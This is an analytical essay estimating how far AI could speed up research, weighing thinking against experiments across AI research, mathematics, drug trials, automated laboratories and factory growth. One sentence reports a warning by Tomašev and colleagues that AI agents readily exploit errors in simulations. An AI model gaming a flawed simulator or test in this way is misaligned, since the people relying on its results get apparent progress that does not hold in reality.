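A rocket engine test lasts seconds or minutes, so a fast AI with good robots and spare engines could get through a development programme quickly, but a trial of a lung drug lasts months at least. Several writers have estimated how much faster research in general could run once AI does the thinking, with answers ranging from hardly any faster to more than a century of progress in a decade. Most of these estimates can be expressed with the variables of the speed-up formula: *p*, the share of a project's time spent thinking; *s*, how much faster thought becomes; and *k*, how much the AI cuts the time spent on experiments.

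### Thirty years, or a century in ten

The lowest estimate comes from the sceptics, who inferred from the early history of aeroplanes that nanotechnology would take thirty years or more. A project that takes thirty years whether people or machines do the thinking has a speed-up of 1, which requires *k* to be 1 and *p* to be almost zero. If people spent ten of those years working out what to try next, an AI that thought instantly would finish in twenty years without running any experiment faster. The sceptics could reply that nanotechnology is harder than aeroplanes and would take people much longer than thirty years, but then the history of aeroplanes would no longer support their estimate.

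Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Each copy works at 10 to 100 times human speed and can run laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to do. He guesses that in 5 to 10 years they would make the progress in biology and medicine that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years, which is about 10 times faster.

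Amodei lists five things that would hold such an AI back. Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed. Some data is missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. A well-behaved AI would also respect human laws and habits, and the laws of physics set further limits. The slow pace of cells and the rules for clinical trials keep *k* low directly. Missing data and chaos do so indirectly, by limiting how often a calculation can replace an experiment. He expects some of these limits to loosen over time, for example if an AI could learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals.

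His forecast does not require an enormous *k*. If thought runs 100 times as fast and thinking took up half of a project's time, the AI must cut experiment time by a factor of 5.3 to make the project 10 times faster. If thinking took up nine tenths of the time, a factor of 1.1 is enough. At the bottom of his range, where thought is only 10 times as fast, *k* must be 10 for any value of *p*.

Amodei's evidence is that progress in biology depends on a small number of discoveries, mostly new tools and techniques. He estimates that biologists make about one of these a year, and that together they drive more than half of the field's progress. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s,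 but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because researchers spent some of those 25 years doing experiments. They didn't show that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses until 2007, and then had to find out how it cuts DNA. A better thinker might have suspected all this sooner and gone straight to the right experiments, but would still have had to do them.

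Amodei also says he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one. Both are speed-ups of at least 100, but the second leaves less time for any single project to finish. Suppose a cure takes five experiments in a row, each lasting a year. No AI could deliver it in one year, but an AI with enough laboratories could work on a thousand such cures in parallel and deliver them all after five years. The speed-up formula describes one project at a time, so it does not include this gain. Working in parallel also would not help someone who needs one particular machine soon.

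### Counting thought instead of speed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse start from the total amount of thinking that goes into research. On the trends they describe, the amount AI systems can contribute grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. They expect AI's contribution to match the combined effort of human researchers within twenty years, and then to keep growing.

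Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because each discovery tends to be harder to find than the last and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in their model and calculate that research effort would have to grow 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. They conservatively project a ten-million-fold increase, which would yield only a little over 300 years of progress.

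This model leaves out experiments. To allow for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the 600 up to 1,000 and multiply by ten, so a century of progress in a decade requires 10,000 times as much thinking. The factor of ten is an assumption, and it relies on more thinking being able to make up for a shortage of experiments. Under the speed-up formula, another tenfold increase in thinking that is already very fast adds almost nothing to the overall speed-up unless it also raises *k*.

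Forethought gives reasons to expect a higher *k*. AI systems could reanalyse old data, and they could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. In some fields they could often use simulations instead of physical experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples include robotics and materials science. The drones and robot hands that learned their skills in simulators support the robotics example. The materials science example is much less convincing, since most of the predicted crystals failed to form in the Florida experiment.

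MacAskill and Moorhouse also count progress as an average over all fields, so the slowest fields do not limit the total. Suppose mathematics and software account for a tenth of all progress and become 91 times faster, while other fields continue at their old pace. Overall progress is then ten times faster (0.1 × 91 + 0.9 = 10), and the world makes a century of progress in a decade even though no experimental field has sped up. Someone could therefore accept this forecast and still agree with the sceptics about engines, batteries and drugs.

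### How much better prediction could get

The debate among philosophers and forecasters over *k* is partly about how well anyone could predict the physical world. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews the argument that unpredictability makes extra intelligence nearly useless beyond some point. Small errors in a forecast grow with time, and for many systems the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, forecasting ten days further ahead would require initial measurements about a thousand times as precise.

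Sotala accepts these limits but points out that humans may be far from them. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn which actions will work, using as few observations as possible. This ability raises *k* in the speed-up formula, because a mind that learns more from each observation needs fewer experiments.

Sotala also describes a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters get much better with experience, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often do not. One reason is that forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, whereas psychologists may never get a clear answer. A mind that thought a million times faster, but had to wait just as long to check its predictions, could spend a very long time repeating its mistakes. Sotala concludes only that nobody can rule out a rapid rise in real-world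 abilities, and he gives no number.

| Estimate | What it covers | Overall speed-up | Assumption about thinking | Assumption about experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics of nanotechnology | one new technology | about 1 | any speed | *k* is 1 and *p* is near zero |
| Amodei | biology and medicine | about 10 | 10 to 100 times as fast, in millions of copies | *k* is between about 1 and 10 |
| Forethought | the average of all fields | 10 or more | 10,000 times as much | ten times more thought makes up for the shortage |
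| Sotala | prediction in general | no figure | better than human | *k* has a limit, perhaps far above the human level |

Everyone in the table accepts that thought could be very fast or very plentiful, so they hardly disagree about *s*. The sceptics and Amodei differ over *p*, because he thinks progress in biology is limited mostly by a lack of ideas, but the widest disagreement is over *k*.

### AI research, where the experiment is a computation

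AI research should be among the easiest kinds of research to speed up, because its experiments are computations. To test a new training method, a researcher trains a model with it and measures how well the model performs. The model is real rather than simulated, so no unmodelled physics can spoil the result. But large training runs are expensive, so researchers usually try ideas on small models first and hope that the results carry over, as aircraft designers do with small models in wind tunnels. Each run also takes time and occupies chips.

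Economists have a formula for this kind of bottleneck:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the rate of progress, K the amount of computing power, L the amount of thinking, and α the weight given to computing. ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is −1, this is the speed-up formula with *s* in place of L, *k* in place of K and 1 − *p* in place of α. If ρ is closer to zero, extra thinking can partly make up for missing computing power. As long as ρ is negative and K stays at its present level of 1, the rate of progress cannot exceed α^(1/ρ), however much thinking the AI does.

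Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula to calculate how much faster AI software could improve with a fixed stock of chips. The last column below gives the *k* that would produce each ceiling if thinking took up half of the time.

| ρ | Highest possible speed-up (α = 0.5) | Equivalent *k* |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 3 |
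| −0.2 | 32 | 16 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 51 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 512 |

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had argued for a ρ of around −0.4, a value economists estimated from American manufacturing. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. One of its reasons is that researchers need experiments, not computing power as such. If they make their algorithms twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

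Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is a good reply to the possible objection that only experiments close to that size count, though it doesn't show that the trend could continue if progress became thirty times faster.

The economic estimates are weak evidence for either side. They mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while the argument about AI involves thousandfold or millionfold increases. Forethought's range rests largely on conversations with AI researchers about how they could use unlimited help, for example to run smaller experiments and stop bad ones early. The note gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI will achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold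 increase in training computation within a year through better software alone.

AI companies have begun to publish measurements, which show that a speed-up on one task can be much larger than the speed-up in research overall. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a speed-up of about 52 times on a test in which a model rewrites training code to run faster. In September 2026, the company said it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI.

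Both statements can be true. The first concerns how fast one program runs, on a test with a clear goal and an automatic score. The second concerns all the work of building a better model, including waiting for training runs and deciding which ideas deserve one. Even if AI did all the coding 52 times faster, a project would run twice as fast only if coding had taken up about 51 percent of its time. If coding had taken up 30 percent, the project would run about 1.4 times as fast. A company has also usually optimised its own training programs already, so it can't expect to make them 52 times faster.

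*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons for caution about such tests. They mostly cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and choosing between them. In real projects, people also have to fit the AI's work into their own, which takes effort that the tests don't measure. Anthropic produced both of its figures itself, and the second is hard to measure even from inside the company, because if progress speeds up in a year when the company also buys many more chips, somebody has to decide how much of the gain came from AI.

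*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work and ran a record number of experiments per person. But the ratio measures labour rather than discoveries, and more computing power may partly explain the record number of experiments.

In pure mathematics, a program can both do the thinking and check the result, so no experiment is needed. DeBardeleben's best example is a public table of the largest known networks of certain kinds. It has 126 entries, and anyone who finds a larger network can have a computer confirm it. Between January and 7 October 2026, mathematicians and their programs broke 192 records across 80 of the entries. The burst coincided with better AI tools, but the table's history is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused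 it.

Even in mathematics, checking results is slow when a program can't do it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems. An average result took roughly three hours of computation. Many of the proofs are in a form that a program can verify, but the rest may contain errors, and human mathematicians will take much longer than three hours to review each one.

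### A new drug and its trials

Drug development is close to the opposite extreme. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule that blocks that target. The company says it went from choosing the target to a candidate drug, now called rentosertib, in 18 months.

It reached that point in early 2021. Zuojun Xu, Feng Ren and colleagues published the first trial of whether the drug helps patients in June 2025, more than four years later. In the trial, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air in one breath at the end than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

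This result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was mainly meant to check safety, so doctors will want much more evidence. The two trials that led to the approval of nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease, followed more than 1,000 patients for a year. As with battery tests, only an early sign that reliably predicts the final result could shorten the year of follow-up.

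In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that testing a new molecule in stages can take a decade. If people need five years to find a candidate and ten to test it, cutting the search to 18 months would make the whole process 1.3 times as fast, and finding the candidate instantly would make it 1.5 times as fast. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has doubled about every nine years, despite decades of better software and faster laboratory screening. Pharmaceutical researchers call this trend Eroom's law (Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards).

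Amodei thinks clinical trials take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. This fits a common rule of thumb that each group in a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal spread between patients. A drug with an effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and one with an effect of 0.8 needs 25. If an AI invented much stronger drugs, their trials would therefore need far fewer patients.

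Amodei gives the example of the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which regulators approved in nine months and, he thinks, could have approved in about two. But those trials were quick partly because the disease was spreading so fast. Pfizer had its result once 170 of its roughly 43,000 volunteers had caught Covid. Amodei also hopes for a drug against ageing, but a trial of one might have to run for decades. He acknowledges this and says researchers would first need reliable biological markers of ageing.

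AI could also make some trials harder to run. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to find treatments that suit only small groups of patients, and recruiting enough volunteers to test such treatments may be difficult.

Better predictions of which drugs will fail would probably help more than faster design. About nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI could raise the success rate from one in ten to one in two, companies would get five times as many drugs from the same number of trials, though each drug would still spend as long in testing as before.

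### Experiments as the scarce input

If thinking becomes much easier and experiments do not, scientists will have far more ideas than they can test. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this change the "scarcity inversion". He expects four things to become scarce: good choices of what to study, access to physical experiments, sound judgements about what the results show, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

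DeBardeleben largely concedes the objection that a clever AI would also be good at choosing questions and checking results. In his view, the things that remain scarce are those reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or an official who can answer for a decision. His employer runs expensive laboratories and has an interest in this conclusion, but that does not make his point about measurements wrong.

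Pal and colleagues let an AI system, working only from its own ideas, build a network of scientific concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took it any further from where it had started. It kept adding concepts and finding new links between them, but at some point a laboratory test would probably have taught it more than another round.

Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They consider simulations too crude to replace experiments in general and warn that AI agents are good at exploiting errors in them. They also argue that an AI could not do without experiments by studying old records, because these usually show which things occur together but not which cause which. They recommend using simulations to filter which ideas get a real test.

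A filter can be valuable even if it is quite inaccurate. Suppose an AI has 10,000 ideas, of which 100 would work, and a laboratory can test 100. Testing at random will find about one that works. Suppose instead that a simulator screens the ideas first, keeping 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. That leaves 80 good ideas and 990 bad ones, so 100 tests will find seven or eight that work. The laboratory finds more than seven times as many working ideas with the same equipment, which amounts to a *k* of about 7.

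DeBardeleben also notes that every project in a batch can look plausible while all of them depend on the same false assumption. He therefore wants laboratories to set aside some capacity for experiments that could prove the current view wrong. This would lower *k* slightly in an ordinary year but might prevent a lot of wasted work later.

### Which replies need new hardware first

Optimists have several ways to get more out of the physical world, and an AI could begin some of them on its first day.

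| Reply | What it improves | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Choose better experiments and reuse old data | results per experiment | nothing new |
| Run more experiments side by side | number of experiments | spare equipment and people, then more of both |
| Automate laboratories | number of experiments, and the gaps between them | robots suited to the work |
| Invent faster instruments | time per experiment | a working instrument that somebody has checked |
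| Build more factories | supply of robots, instruments and laboratories | the first automated factories and power stations |

Forethought suggests that people could at first move into laboratory work directed by AI scientists, with robots taking over later. This would allow many more parallel experiments without waiting for new robots, though the people would still need equipment and training. DeBardeleben thinks automated laboratories will help most where samples, procedures and instruments are standard, as they were in Berkeley's robotic materials laboratory. He expects them to help much less in fields that depend on rare observations, field trips or huge facilities like particle accelerators.

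Faster instruments can greatly speed up research. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude since the first one, mostly because engineers invented better machines. But an AI system would have to develop such a machine before using it, which is an engineering project with its own prototypes and failures. It would also have to show that the new instrument's readings are right, usually by comparing them with an older instrument's.

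More factories would eventually supply everything else in the table. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly this could happen if AI could do any human work at a competitive cost. Binder uses US government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. A fully automated economy would not run short of workers, since robots could build more robots, and it could put most of its output into growing. Binder calculates that it could double its physical output about once a year with existing technology, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

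Critics often object that some jobs will resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, they could leave the other nineteen to machines, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. This is a fair answer if machines can do those nineteen tasks. He thinks they can. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so he concludes that robots mainly lack enough intelligence. But his tables describe factories staffed by people, and nobody has yet run a large industry without human workers.

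The annual doubling also applies only once the automated economy exists. Binder expects that, starting from today's factories, total output would take several years to double, because there are few autonomous robots and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then double again in another two.

If the number of laboratories grew as fast as the electricity supply, there would be four times as many after six years. Amodei predicts a century of progress in biology in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. For most of that time, the AI would therefore have to speed up research mainly by making better use of existing laboratories.
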